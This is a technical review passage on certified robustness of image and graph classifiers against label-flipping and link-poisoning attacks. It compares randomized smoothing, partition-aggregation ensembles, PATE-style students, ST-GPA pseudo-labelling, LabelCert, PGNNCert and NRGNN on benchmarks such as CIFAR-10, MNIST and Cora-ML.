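*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the main earlier certificate against label flipping. In principle, the defender flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a classifier on the whole dataset rather than on separate partitions, and records its prediction for the test image. The defender repeats this for every possible pattern of flips and returns the most common prediction. The attacker's flips have little effect as long as they are few compared with the random ones and the most common prediction leads by a large enough margin.

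For two classes, if the winner has a share p of the votes, the prediction withstands r flips whenever

$$4p(1-p) \le \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{2r(1-2q)}$$

With q = 0.12, a winner with 99% of the votes withstands only one label flip. To certify 100 flips, the losing share has to be below about 10⁻¹³², and no defender could establish that by training classifiers and counting votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore restricted themselves to linear classifiers fitted by least squares to fixed features. Such a classifier's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the images, so they could calculate a bound on the losing share without sampling. A larger q lowers the share the winner needs but also makes the classifiers worse.

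On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothing method certified half of the test images against 175 flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. Both methods used SimCLR features, so the features probably don't explain most of the difference, although Rosenfeld and colleagues compressed theirs to 128 numbers per image. On MNIST, according to Levine and Feizi, the smoothing method had a clean accuracy below 60% and could not certify most images against 200 flips, while SS-DPA reached 93.9% and 645 flips. This comparison is less informative because Rosenfeld and colleagues used only 30 simple statistical components as features, and better features might have closed part of the gap.

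The smoothing defence had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips on a small data set of dog and fish photographs with 1,800 training images. Attacks with at most 23 flips could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions on the same data set.

### One label per classifier

Levine and Feizi's most extreme result comes from a simplified task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. The training set has 13,007 images, and they used the same number of partitions, so each base classifier has a single label.

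1. A clustering algorithm divides the unlabelled images into two groups. It uses no labels, so all the classifiers can share the result.
2. Each base classifier takes its one labelled image and gives that image's label to the whole group to which it belongs. The other group gets the other label.
3. A test image belongs to whichever group has the nearer centre, and each base classifier votes for the label it gave to that group.

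There are only two ways to label the groups, so the vote counts how many training labels favour each. The ensemble's clean accuracy is 95.5%, and every correct prediction withstands 5,952 label flips. This margin implies that 12,456 training labels agree with the winning assignment and 551 disagree. An attacker must change at least 5,953 labels, nearly 46% of the total, to switch the majority. Certified accuracy therefore stays at 95.5% up to 5,952 flips and then drops to zero, because a different majority would swap the labels of both groups at once. The best certified accuracy Rosenfeld and colleagues reported for large attacks on this task was below 70%, at up to 2,000 flips.

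This is closer to pseudo-labelling than the main version of SS-DPA, since each classifier spreads one real label over thousands of images. It works because images of the two digits form two well-separated groups based on their pixels. Labels are needed only to identify which digit each group is, and 13,007 labels are far more than enough for that. Photographs of cats and dogs don't separate so neatly, and with ten classes one label would not be enough to identify all the groups.

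### Training a single student on the votes

A thousand classifiers are awkward to deploy, so the defender might prefer to have the ensemble label a pool of unlabelled images and then train one new model on those pseudo-labels. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) did this to protect privacy. Its method, PATE, trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the sensitive data and has them vote on the classes of public images. PATE adds random noise to the vote counts, and the winning classes become the labels for a "student" model. The student also learns from public images that the teachers never labelled.

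The student can be more accurate than the ensemble of teachers. On MNIST with 250 teachers, the average teacher scored 83.9% and the noisy vote 93.2%, while a student with only 100 labels from the teachers scored 98.0%. A single model trained on all the data scored 99.2%. On photographs of house numbers, the noisy vote scored 87.8%, and the student scored 90.7% with 1,000 labels but 82.7% with 500. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) suggests that this design could also help against poisoning.

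The ensemble's certificate, however, does not apply to the student, which learns from the combined votes and so depends on every partition. If the defender leaves out the noise, trusts the public images, and trains the student deterministically, the student is guaranteed to stay the same only if all its pseudo-labels do. This guarantee covers all of the student's predictions at once, but it is only as large as the smallest robust margin among the pseudo-labels. With hundreds of pseudo-labels, at least one vote will probably be nearly tied. One poisoned item can then change that pseudo-label, and the proof does not bound the effect on the student.

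In practice the damage would probably be small. Papernot and colleagues found that the winning class led the runner-up by more than 60% of the teachers on average. With 250 teachers that is a lead of 150 votes, or a margin of about 75, so a handful of poisoned items could change only the few pseudo-labels with close votes. But this reasoning covers only likely attacks, so it doesn't certify robustness.

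Discarding the close votes does not stop a poisoned item from changing the student's training set. If the defender keeps only the pseudo-labels with a margin of at least 10, a poisoned item can reduce a margin from 10 to 9 and so remove an example.

The noise in PATE provides weaker protection through differential privacy, which limits how much one training example can change the probability of any outcome. In its strict form, the limit is a factor of e^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) prove in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that r poisoned items can then raise an attacker's chance of success by a factor of at most e^(rε). Papernot and colleagues report ε = 2.04 for the MNIST student, with a tiny additional failure probability. If the student has a 1% chance of misclassifying a particular image after clean training, one poisoned item could raise this to about 8% and two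 could raise it to 59%. With three, the limit exceeds 100% and so provides no protection.

Even this is generous, because the value of 2.04 depends on how strongly these teachers agreed. With 5.80, the value that holds for any votes, the limit is meaningless after one item. Ma and colleagues' attacks on other private learners did less damage than the theory allows, so the real protection may be better than these numbers. Still, a defender who needs a certificate against hundreds of flips has to keep the ensemble and use its votes for the final predictions.

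### If the attacker can change images

SS-DPA's guarantee holds only if the images are trusted. An inserted image shifts the sorted list, but the defender could fix this by returning to the pixel-sum rule. More seriously, the image also enters the training of the shared features, which all the base classifiers use, so one poisoned image could change every vote, however large the margin.

Attackers can target feature learning without controlling any labels. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) lists PatchSearch, a defence that looks for images with a planted patch and filters them out before training. A filter may stop such an attack, but it can't restore the proof because it might miss some poisoned images.

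The defender could instead take the features from data that the attacker can't reach. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this for three of their tasks, though they did it to get good features, not to guard against poisoned inputs. For the dog and fish photographs, they trained a network on ImageNet, a large image collection, after removing every dog and fish. For the digits 1 and 7, they trained one on the other eight digits. For film reviews, they used a version of Word2Vec, which turns words into lists of numbers, that had already been trained on Google News. The certificate would cover inserted images as well as flipped labels if the defender used features from a trusted outside source and the pixel-sum rule, and if each base classifier used only the images in its own partition. But the base classifiers would then no longer share the unlabelled images, and the guarantee would be only as good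 as the defender's reasons for trusting the outside data.

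## Pseudo-labels inside each partition: ST-GPA against label flipping

SS-DPA avoids running a full semi-supervised method in every partition because that would take too long on 50,000 images. A graph neural network trains on a much smaller citation network in seconds, so Gosch and colleagues could generate pseudo-labels separately in every partition. They call the method deep Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation, or ST-GPA.

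The threat model is the same as for SS-DPA. The attacker can flip labels, but the defender trusts the nodes' features and the links between them. In a citation network, for example, the words and references might come from a reliable archive, while volunteers of unknown reliability assigned the subjects.

### Too few labels to split

The main test case is Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers in seven classes. Gosch and colleagues train on 30% of the papers, which gives them 843 labels. Splitting these into 80 partitions leaves about ten labels in each, compared with 50 in each when CIFAR-10's labels are split into 1,000 partitions.

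Only half of those ten labels train the network. That leaves about five labels for seven classes, so at least two classes have no training example. If the classes were equally common, three would be missing on average. Because training on so little data is unstable, Gosch and colleagues train the network for 200 passes over the data and keep the version with the lowest loss on the other half of the labels.

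A plain ensemble of GCNs has a clean accuracy close to 40% with 80 partitions and just over 20% with 100. A single GCN trained on all the labels reaches 78.77%. Guessing among seven equally common classes would give 14%.

The plain ensemble fails even though every base classifier has the whole graph. A two-layer GCN learns only from papers within two links of a labelled one, so five labels let it use the words of very roughly 160 of the 2,810 papers in training.

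The shortage of labels also limits the guarantee. The robust margin can't exceed k/2, so 80 partitions can certify at most 40 flips, under 5% of the training labels. Certifying 140 flips would take about 280 partitions, and even with 40% of the papers labelled, each partition would average four labels. Gosch and colleagues consider more than 100 partitions impractical with 843 labels, because some would have no labels. If the labels fell at random into 200 partitions, about three would be empty.

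### From ten labels to several hundred

ST-GPA adds pseudo-labels between the splitting and the final training. The whole procedure against label flipping has six steps.

1. **Split the labels.** The defender applies a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, to the features of each labelled node. The remainder after division by k decides which partition gets the label.
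2. **Spread the labels along the links.** In each partition, label propagation uses only that partition's labels to give every node a score for every class. The t highest-scoring nodes for each class receive that class as a pseudo-label.
3. **Self-train.** A graph neural network trains on the real labels and the new pseudo-labels. Its t most confident predictions for each class become further pseudo-labels.
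4. **Train the base classifier.** Another network trains on all the labels the partition now has.
5. **Vote.** Each base classifier votes on the class of the test node.
6. **Compute the robust margin** from the vote counts, with the same formula as for images.

Propagation comes before self-training because a network trained on only a few labels produces unreliable pseudo-labels. Once the base classifiers are trained, certifying another node only requires counting their votes on it.

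Label propagation repeats one update:

$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \tilde{A} S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha)\,Y$$

Y has a row for each node and a column for each class. An entry is 1 if the node has a real label of that class in the partition, and 0 otherwise. The scores S start equal to Y. The matrix Ã holds the links. If two linked nodes have d and d′ links, their entry is 1/√(dd′), which stops heavily linked nodes from dominating. In each round, a node takes a share α of its score from its neighbours and 1 − α from its own real label, if it has one. Gosch and colleagues set α to 0.9 and stop when the scores settle or after 100 rounds.

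Suppose three papers form a chain and only the first has a label. After one round, the second paper has a score of 0.64 for that class and the third still has 0. The third paper receives some of the score in the second round, and the scores eventually settle at about 0.31, 0.33 and 0.21. The middle paper's score is slightly higher than the labelled one's because it receives score from two neighbours. The survey *Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) calls this rule "local and global consistency" and distinguishes it from basic label propagation, which holds the given labels fixed. The difference does little harm here because the real labels stay in the training set whatever their nodes score.

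The scores settle at

$$S = (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \alpha^i \tilde{A}^i\, Y$$

so the weight of a walk of i links shrinks as α^i, as *Optimizing Diffusion Rate and Label Reliability in a Graph-Based Semi-supervised Classifier* (2022) points out. With α = 0.9, a walk of ten links still has a factor of 0.35, while with α = 0.5 it has 0.001. A high value therefore looks right when ten labels have to cover 2,810 papers. But in Gosch and colleagues' tests, α made little difference anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99. This is probably because step 2 uses only the order of the scores, and a distant node with a tiny score can still rank above nodes that are even further away. The two extremes do fail. At α = 0 the labels don't spread at all. At α = 1 they count only at the start, and repeated averaging gradually ranks the nodes by their number of links, in the same order for every class.

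With the default t of 50 and seven classes, each pseudo-labelling step adds at most 350 pseudo-labels to about ten real labels. After both steps, a partition could have up to 700 pseudo-labels, close to the 843 real labels available to the single GCN. The actual number is probably lower, because both steps can choose the same nodes.

If a class has no real label in a partition, propagation has nothing to spread for that class, and the network trained in step 3 has no genuine example of it. With ten labels and seven equally common classes, each class would be missing from about a fifth of the partitions, so about 17 of the 80 classifiers would have no sound basis for voting for that class. Even if the other 63 all voted correctly, the margin could be as low as (63 − 17)/2 = 23, compared with a maximum of 40.

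### Why one flipped label still costs only one vote

The certificate requires each base classifier to be a deterministic function of trusted data and its own partition. In ST-GPA, the trusted data are features and links, and each partition is a small set of labels. Propagation, self-training and final training use only these inputs. The hash ignores labels, so flipping a label can't move it to another partition.

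If an attacker flips one of the ten labels in a partition, propagation may give the wrong class to dozens of papers around the mislabelled one. The self-training network trains on these wrong labels and adds more of its own, and the final classifier may end up wrong about every paper in the graph. The guarantee is unaffected, because in the proof a single flip already counts as losing that partition's whole vote.

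Self-training is therefore much safer inside each partition than in a single model trained on all the data, where nothing would stop a wrong label from spreading. The defender can choose the pseudo-labelling method with the best accuracy on clean data, without considering how it handles wrong labels.

Every training choice has to keep the partitions isolated from one another. If a shared validation set were used to pick the best training pass, one flipped label in it could affect all 80 classifiers. Gosch and colleagues set aside 10% of the labels for validation but never used them. Picking the pass with half of each partition's own labels instead lowers accuracy but keeps the partitions separate.

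Tuning t on all the labels would cause the same problem. Gosch and colleagues chose t = 50 after comparing results on Cora-ML and used it for every graph, so flipped labels in the other graphs could not have changed it.

The guarantee also assumes that the links are unaltered, because one altered link would affect propagation in every partition and could change every vote. A separate version of ST-GPA, which splits the links and adds artificial ones, covers this attack.

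### How much accuracy came back

Gosch and colleagues tested ST-GPA with GCN, GAT and APPNP networks. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP first predicts from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions along the links. The table describes the four main test graphs and gives the accuracy of single networks trained without splitting.

| Network | Classes | Training labels | Partitions | Labels per partition | Single GCN (%) | Single GAT (%) | Single APPNP (%) |
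|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7 | 843 | 80 | 10.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 85.1 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 633 | 80 | 7.9 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Cora | 7 | 812 | 80 | 10.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 83.4 |
| PubMed | 3 | 5,915 | 500 | 11.8 | 83.7 | 79.0 | 87.5 |

With pseudo-labels, the ensembles' clean accuracy generally returned to between 70% and 80%. On Cora-ML it rose to around 80% with all three network types. That is about twice the plain GCN ensemble's accuracy and roughly equal to a single GCN's, but below a single APPNP's.

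Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the number of flips increased, because more accurate classifiers win their votes by larger margins.

The single GCN is a fairly weak baseline, however. On Cora it scored 76.2% with 812 labels, whereas the GCN of Li and colleagues scored 80% with 140. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the test sets differ, but Gosch and colleagues' networks are also very small, with eight hidden units. Matching such a network doesn't show that an ensemble can match the best undefended model, though the improvement over the plain ensemble doesn't depend on this baseline.

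The reported spread also leaves out variation from the choice of labelled papers, which could matter a good deal with ten labels per partition. Gosch and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, but the seeds changed only the networks' initial weights, not the division into training and test nodes. Li and colleagues, by contrast, drew new labels for every run.

The method also worked with NodeFormer, a much newer design. It is a graph transformer, which can pass information between any two nodes, not just linked ones. On Cora-ML with 40 partitions of about 21 labels each, pseudo-labels raised NodeFormer's certified accuracy from 20% to over 70%. Without them, it learned very little from so few labels.

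Gosch and colleagues then moved to four larger or denser graphs:

- Wiki-CS has 11,701 nodes and about 216,000 links, with 586 training labels.
- Amazon-Photo has 7,650 nodes and about 238,000 links, with 4,590 training labels.
- Amazon-Computers has 13,752 nodes and about 492,000 links, with 8,251 training labels.
- ogbn-arxiv has 169,343 nodes and about 1.2 million links, with 9,600 training labels spread over 40 classes.

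The experiments on Wiki-CS and ogbn-arxiv kept only a tenth of the usual training labels, so that labels would be scarce even with a moderate number of partitions. Pseudo-labels again recovered much of the clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on the small size of citation networks like Cora. However, all these graphs have many links between nodes of the same class, and propagation relies on those links.

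All of these label-flipping experiments used clean labels. The gain from 40% to 80% on Cora-ML recovers accuracy that the defence had lost by splitting the labels. It doesn't show that ST-GPA can repair a model trained on poisoned labels. Gosch and colleagues tried one real attack on their ensembles, but it altered links rather than labels, so the evidence that ST-GPA resists label flipping is the mathematical proof.

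The proof covers only a small number of flips, so it doesn't help when labels are unreliable throughout. If a tenth of Cora-ML's 843 training labels were wrong, that would be 84 labels, more than twice the 40 that the certificate could cover at most with 80 partitions. If the wrong labels were spread at random, only about a third of the partitions would contain none of them. In the others, propagation could turn each wrong label into dozens of wrong pseudo-labels. The vote might still be correct, since the classifiers would make different mistakes, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

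Another kind of defence tries to make training less sensitive to bad labels. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) proposes one called CoLAT, which combines a detector for suspect labels with adversarial training, which trains the model on labels flipped to do as much harm as possible. The paper notes that few defences have addressed label poisoning on graphs.

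### Choosing the number of pseudo-labels

A larger t gives more pseudo-labels but lowers their quality. On Cora-ML with 80 partitions, values of 1 to 10 gave the next network too little to learn from. Results were best between about 50 and 200 and got worse from 600 upwards.

The size of the graph limits how large t can usefully be. Cora-ML has about 400 papers in an average class, so if 600 are chosen for that class, at least a third are wrong. Across all classes, t = 600 requires 4,200 pseudo-labels, but the graph has only 2,810 papers. At t = 50, propagation picks an eighth of an average class and can stay close to the real labels. The rule Li and colleagues used to set t gave 72 per class on Cora, a graph of nearly the same size as Cora-ML, which is within the best range.

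A good t should therefore depend on the graph. On ogbn-arxiv, an average class has over 4,000 nodes, so 50 is very cautious and a larger value might do better. Using the same t for every class is also a problem when classes differ greatly in size, because a class with only 30 members can't supply 50 correct pseudo-labels. Gosch and colleagues kept t at 50 on every graph, partly because larger values need more computing.

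They also tested label propagation against ParWalks, the random walk that Li and colleagues had used. The two gave similar certified accuracy on most graphs, but on CiteSeer label propagation was about 10% worse. Label propagation scales better, because ParWalks needs the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every node. For ogbn-arxiv, the inverse would have nearly 29 billion entries and take up more than 100 gigabytes, while each round of label propagation only goes through the graph's 1.2 million links. The inverse depends only on the links, so the defender could compute it once and share it between partitions without weakening the certificate, but it would still be too large for most machines. On a small graph like CiteSeer, ParWalks may be the better choice.

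Training a Cora-ML partition took 6.4 seconds on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so all 80 took under nine minutes. The two pseudo-labelling steps took almost two-thirds of that time, nearly tripling the training time of a plain ensemble. A partition of ogbn-arxiv took 41 seconds. The total time grows in proportion to the number of partitions, but they can be trained independently on several machines.

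### An exact certificate for comparison

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents LabelCert, the main earlier certificate for label flipping on graphs. LabelCert certifies a single network, without partitions or a vote, by computing the worst that an attacker could do to that network.

It can do this because very wide neural networks are mathematically simpler than narrow ones. In the limit of infinite width, and with a suitable loss function, a trained network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. This classifier compares nodes using a table of similarities called the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the network's design, the features and the links, but not on the labels. For two classes, LabelCert works as follows.

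1. It states the attacker's problem, which is to find up to r label flips that push the test node's score across the boundary between the classes after retraining.
2. It replaces the retraining with a set of conditions that the trained support vector machine must satisfy. This is possible because its training problem is convex, so any solution that meets the conditions is optimal.
3. It rewrites these conditions as linear constraints, some of them on variables that can only be 0 or 1, and passes the whole problem to a standard solver.

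If the best attack leaves the node on the same side of the boundary, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solver has found a successful attack. The answer is exact for the infinitely wide network, whereas a partition certificate only gives a lower bound on robustness.

Exact solving takes a lot of computation because the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. For m labels, there are 3m of these variables with two classes and 3Km + K − 1 with K classes. Twenty labels in two classes need 60, but the full Cora-ML training set would need 17,709. Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 100 to 200 labels, which is too few for even the smallest of their graphs.

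They therefore compared the two methods on a reduced version of Cora-ML with only the two largest classes. In Sabanayagam and colleagues' set-up, this graph has 20 training labels, ten per class, so flipping 5% of them changes one label and flipping 10% changes two.

| Certified accuracy (%) | One flip (5%) | Two flips (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 36.2 ± 1.4 |
| LabelCert | 68.7 ± 6.8 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

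ST-GPA splits the labels among partitions, which is a disadvantage when there are only twenty. Withstanding two flips takes at least four partitions, which leaves at most five labels in each on average. ST-GPA's guaranteed accuracy still came close to LabelCert's at one flip and was slightly higher at two. ST-GPA's lower bound can exceed LabelCert's exact result because the bound is for an ensemble, while LabelCert gives the true worst case for a single undefended network.

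However, this comparison is small, and ST-GPA's results at one flip varied so much between runs that the two-point difference is not meaningful. The choice of network also matters more than the choice of method. At one flip, Sabanayagam and colleagues certified 79.1% with APPNP, well above either figure in the table, but only 52.8% with GraphSAGE.

LabelCert's results also help explain why a defence is needed. On CiteSeer with 120 training labels, a single GCN had a clean accuracy of 66%, but its certified accuracy was 10.7% at one flip and zero at two. Because the certificate is exact, most of the nodes that the GCN classified correctly had at least one training label whose flip alone would have changed the prediction.

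Those figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose different flips for each test node, and so is ST-GPA's certified accuracy. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate, in which the attacker must use one set of flips against all test nodes. On the two-class Cora-ML graph with four of the 20 labels flipped, the node-by-node certificate guaranteed no predictions for any of the networks, while the collective one guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same for the networks they compared. ST-GPA has no collective certificate, so its published curves probably understate how well it would withstand a single poisoned data set.

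## Which step comes first: co-training, self-training and pseudo-edges

ST-GPA's pseudo-labelling steps can run in any order. The order affects the base classifiers' accuracy but not whether the certificate holds, so a defender can choose it by experiment.

### Testing the order

Gosch and colleagues tried different orders of co-training (by label propagation) and self-training against label flipping, first on Cora-ML with 80 partitions and then on other graphs. They also trained an ensemble after each step to see what that step added. Co-training followed by self-training generally gave the best certified accuracy, which supports using that order by default. They plot the results but don't give numbers for the differences in accuracy between orders.

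Their explanation is that self-training has to begin by training a network. In a Cora-ML partition, the network must learn which of 2,879 word features matter from about ten labels. Label propagation needs no training because it follows the links, and every partition has all the links, however few labels it has.

### One partition, both ways round

If Cora-ML's seven classes are equally common, ten random labels in a partition cover about 5.5 of them on average.

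If co-training goes first, label propagation starts from all ten labels. For each class they cover, it labels the 50 papers most closely linked to the real examples. It will probably make most of its mistakes on papers that border two subjects. The self-training network then has a few hundred labels instead of ten. That is enough to learn the typical vocabulary of most subjects, so it can label papers that are far from any real label but use the same words.

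If self-training goes first, the network trains on only five of the ten real labels, and these cover about 3.8 of the seven classes. It still has to pick its 50 most confident papers for each class. For the three or so classes missing from its training data, even the highest scores are low, so roughly 160 of the 350 pseudo-labels are close to random guesses. Label propagation then starts from 360 labels, only ten of them real, and gives them all equal weight. It spreads the guesses to neighbouring papers and can't correct them from the papers' text, which it ignores. Neither step removes labels that the other has added, so the final classifier trains on all these mistakes.

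Starting with co-training reduces the number of missing classes to about 1.5 but doesn't eliminate the problem. The incorrect pseudo-labels enter at the last pseudo-labelling step, so only the final classifier can learn from them.

*Deep Insights into Noisy Pseudo Labeling on Graph Data* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how labelling errors spread. In a two-layer graph network, a mislabelled node distorts the predictions for nodes up to two links away, and the next round of pseudo-labels is based on those predictions.

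### When self-training might go first

The advantage of starting with propagation should shrink as partitions get more labels. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of label propagation and a plain GCN at several label rates. For each network, the table gives the largest number of labels at which propagation was more accurate than the GCN, and the next number they tried.

| Network | Labels | Propagation (%) | GCN (%) |
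|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27 | 62.3 | 56.9 |
| Cora | 54 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| CiteSeer | 17 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| CiteSeer | 33 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| PubMed | 20 | 65.4 | 56.3 |
| PubMed | 59 | 66.8 | 76.6 |

Gosch and colleagues' partitions of these three networks have only 8 to 12 labels each, which is in the range where propagation does better. A defender who needed to certify only ten flips on Cora-ML could use 20 partitions with about 42 labels each. That is close to the crossover on Cora, so the order might matter little, or the opposite order might work better. The comparison is only a rough guide, because it measures accuracy on all test papers, while pseudo-labelling uses only the highest-scoring ones.

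Early mistakes also do less harm when there are more real labels to outweigh them. Wang and colleagues applied Sun and colleagues' multi-stage method to a GCN on LastFMAsia, a graph with 7,624 nodes in 18 classes and about 380 training labels. They found that 66% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, but the GCN's accuracy still rose from 78.5% to 79.5%.

Weak graph structure could reverse the order too. Propagation was barely ahead on CiteSeer even with 17 labels, because links there are a poor guide to subject. It also can't reach papers with no path of links to a labelled one. Gosch and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by keeping only the largest connected part of each graph, which leaves 2,110 papers in CiteSeer, compared with 3,327 in Li and colleagues' version. On a graph with many separate fragments, self-training might be the better first step.

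### Splitting the links

Gosch and colleagues defend against an attacker who can alter links. They trust the labels and features, so every base classifier gets all the papers and training labels but only its own share of the links. A hash of the two linked papers' features determines which classifier gets each link. Adding or deleting a link affects one classifier's vote, and moving a link affects two.

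Cora-ML has 7,981 links among 2,810 papers. Dividing the links into 50 partitions leaves about 160 in each, and dividing them into 800 leaves about ten. A GCN without links is equivalent to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that here classifies each paper by its words alone.

ST-GPA replaces the missing links with pseudo-edges, which are links that a model adds between nodes it assigns to the same class. Each partition goes through four steps.

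1. A graph neural network trains on the partition's links and all the labels. It then predicts a class for every paper, with a confidence score.
2. Within each predicted class, the method ranks pairs of papers by the sum of their two confidence scores.
3. It adds the highest-ranked pairs as links until there are ε times as many pseudo-edges as there were links in the original graph.
4. A second network trains on the real links and the pseudo-edges together, and this network votes.

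If three papers in one predicted class have confidence scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the first two form the best pair, with a sum of 1.96, and the first and third come next, with 1.89. Because the most confident papers appear in many of the top pairs, a small ε can leave most of the graph without pseudo-edges. With ε = 1, Cora-ML gets about 1,140 pseudo-edges per class, which could all lie among just 48 papers. With ε = 20, they would have to involve at least 214 of the roughly 400 papers in an average class. But a larger ε also adds more wrong pseudo-edges. The best value varied widely between graphs of similar size, and Gosch and colleagues capped it at 20 in most experiments to limit computation.

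The method sorts the papers in each class by confidence and considers a pair only after considering all the pairs certain to score higher. This makes the search time nearly proportional to the size of the graph. Ranking every possible pair would be slow, since PubMed has about 194 million of them.

### Comparing with a model that ignores links

Poisoned links can't harm an MLP, because it never uses them. Its certified accuracy is the same as its clean accuracy, however many links the attacker changes. A certificate against altered links is therefore useful only where the certified accuracy is higher than an MLP's, and Gosch and colleagues leave out the parts of their curves that fall below the MLP's accuracy.

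The MLP scores 74.0% on Cora-ML, 70.4% on CiteSeer, 67.8% on Cora and 73.1% on PubMed. On CiteSeer it beats a single GCN trained on all the links, which scores 67.5%. Without pseudo-edges, an ensemble of GCNs on Cora-ML falls below the MLP once there are more than about 30 partitions. An ensemble small enough to match the MLP could therefore withstand at most 15 altered links, whereas the MLP needs no defence against them.

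With pseudo-edges and 800 partitions, the ensembles beat the MLP on both Cora-ML and PubMed, and certified accuracy fell slowly as the number of altered links rose. The largest possible margin is 400 links, about 5% of those in Cora-ML. Clean accuracy was around 76% with GCN, GAT and APPNP. Cora-ML leaves little room for a gain, since even a single GCN with all the links is less than five points better than the MLP.

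The real links probably contribute little to the gain. An average Cora-ML paper has fewer than six, and each belongs to one partition, so deleting all of them would change at most about six of the 800 votes. With ten real links per partition, the first network is also nearly an MLP, and its pseudo-edges depend almost entirely on words and labels. The improvement would then come mainly from self-training. A harder test would compare this result with the same procedure run without real links, which would be immune to any attack on the links. Gosch and colleagues do not report this comparison.

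### PGNNCert and the strength of the baseline

An earlier method, PGNNCert, splits the links without adding pseudo-edges. Li, Pang and colleagues presented it in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) and designed it to cover altered links, injected nodes and changed features together. One version puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same partition, so an injected node changes only one vote however many links it has. Gosch and colleagues object that the guarantee for changed features works only when classifying whole graphs, because in node classification every partition contains every node.

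On Cora-ML with 60 partitions, PGNNCert has a certified accuracy of 58.8% at 25 changes. Li, Pang and colleagues compared it with other certified defences but not with an MLP, which ignores links. When Gosch and colleagues ran PGNNCert's code on the original data splits, it did worse than an MLP on every data set they tested, so a defender facing an attack on links alone would have done better to use the MLP. ST-GPA beat the MLP on the same splits, and its advantage extended to larger attacks when it used 600 partitions instead of 60. PGNNCert's code ran out of memory with larger numbers of partitions.

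On PubMed, however, Gosch and colleagues' MLP may be a weak baseline. It scores 73.1%, while Li, Pang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83% to 85% for PGNNCert with GCNs. With PGNNCert's default of 50 partitions, each partition has only about 890 links for 19,717 papers, so at least nine in ten papers have no link in it. PGNNCert's base classifiers are therefore close to MLPs too. Gosch and colleagues' MLP has only eight hidden units, and a better one might score well above 73.1%. Some of the structure certificates that beat their MLP on PubMed might not beat a stronger one.

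### Protecting labels and links together

To certify against both attacks, ST-GPA splits the labels and the links into the same number of sets and gives each base classifier one set of labels and one set of links. The robust margin then covers the total number of changes, so a margin of 20 allows for, say, 12 flipped labels and 8 added links.

Link prediction comes first, then co-training, then self-training. Co-training propagates labels along links, and without pseudo-edges there are too few links to follow. Splitting PubMed into 200 partitions leaves about 220 links in each, which can connect at most 440 of the 19,717 papers. Link prediction adds the pseudo-edges that label propagation needs, and propagation then produces enough labels for self-training. Gosch and colleagues justify the order by these dependencies and by their label-flipping experiments. For the joint attack, they compare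 different numbers of rounds but not different orders.

Link prediction, like self-training, is weak as a first step because it has to train a network on the partition's few real labels. This is less of a problem on PubMed, where each of 200 partitions has about 30 labels for three classes, than on Cora-ML, where each would have about four labels for seven classes.

Dai, Aggarwal and Wang (2021) had already used a similar order in *NRGNN* to train on graphs with few labels, some of them wrong. Their method adds links between unlabelled and labelled nodes, uses the denser graph to produce pseudo-labels, and then trains a final classifier with further links to the pseudo-labelled nodes. After randomly changing 20% of the training labels, they tested a simple version that links papers with similar words.

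| Accuracy (%) | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN on the original graph | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| Links to labelled papers added | 74.0 | 66.4 |
| GCN retrained on the new graph | 75.4 | 66.5 |
| Pseudo-labels and links to them added | 77.1 | 68.0 |

Adding links between pairs of unlabelled papers made almost no difference, so the benefit came from bringing papers closer to a label. The full NRGNN method, which learns where to add links, reached 80.4% accuracy on Cora, compared with 75.6% for ordinary self-training. Unlike ST-GPA's results on clean data, this result shows recovery from damage caused by wrong labels. But the errors were random rather than chosen by an attacker, and NRGNN provides no certificate. Dai and colleagues also did not test the reverse order.

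### How much repetition helps

ST-GPA can repeat the three steps, so that better pseudo-labels lead to better pseudo-edges and vice versa. On PubMed with 200 partitions, the first round brought most of the improvement. Later rounds added only a little, possibly because by the second round the training data consists mostly of the method's earlier predictions.

Repetition can also do harm. Wang and colleagues repeatedly added pseudo-edges to the Amazon-Photo graph, choosing node pairs at random and using the model to decide which to link. The rate at which the model ranked a real link above a false one rose at first, then dropped suddenly from 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Wrong pseudo-edges are especially harmful because the model takes them as input in the next round, so they change its predictions even before it retrains.

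Wang and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding only the most confident predictions, averaged over several randomly altered copies of the graph. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the resulting error rate is at most

$$2(q + A)$$

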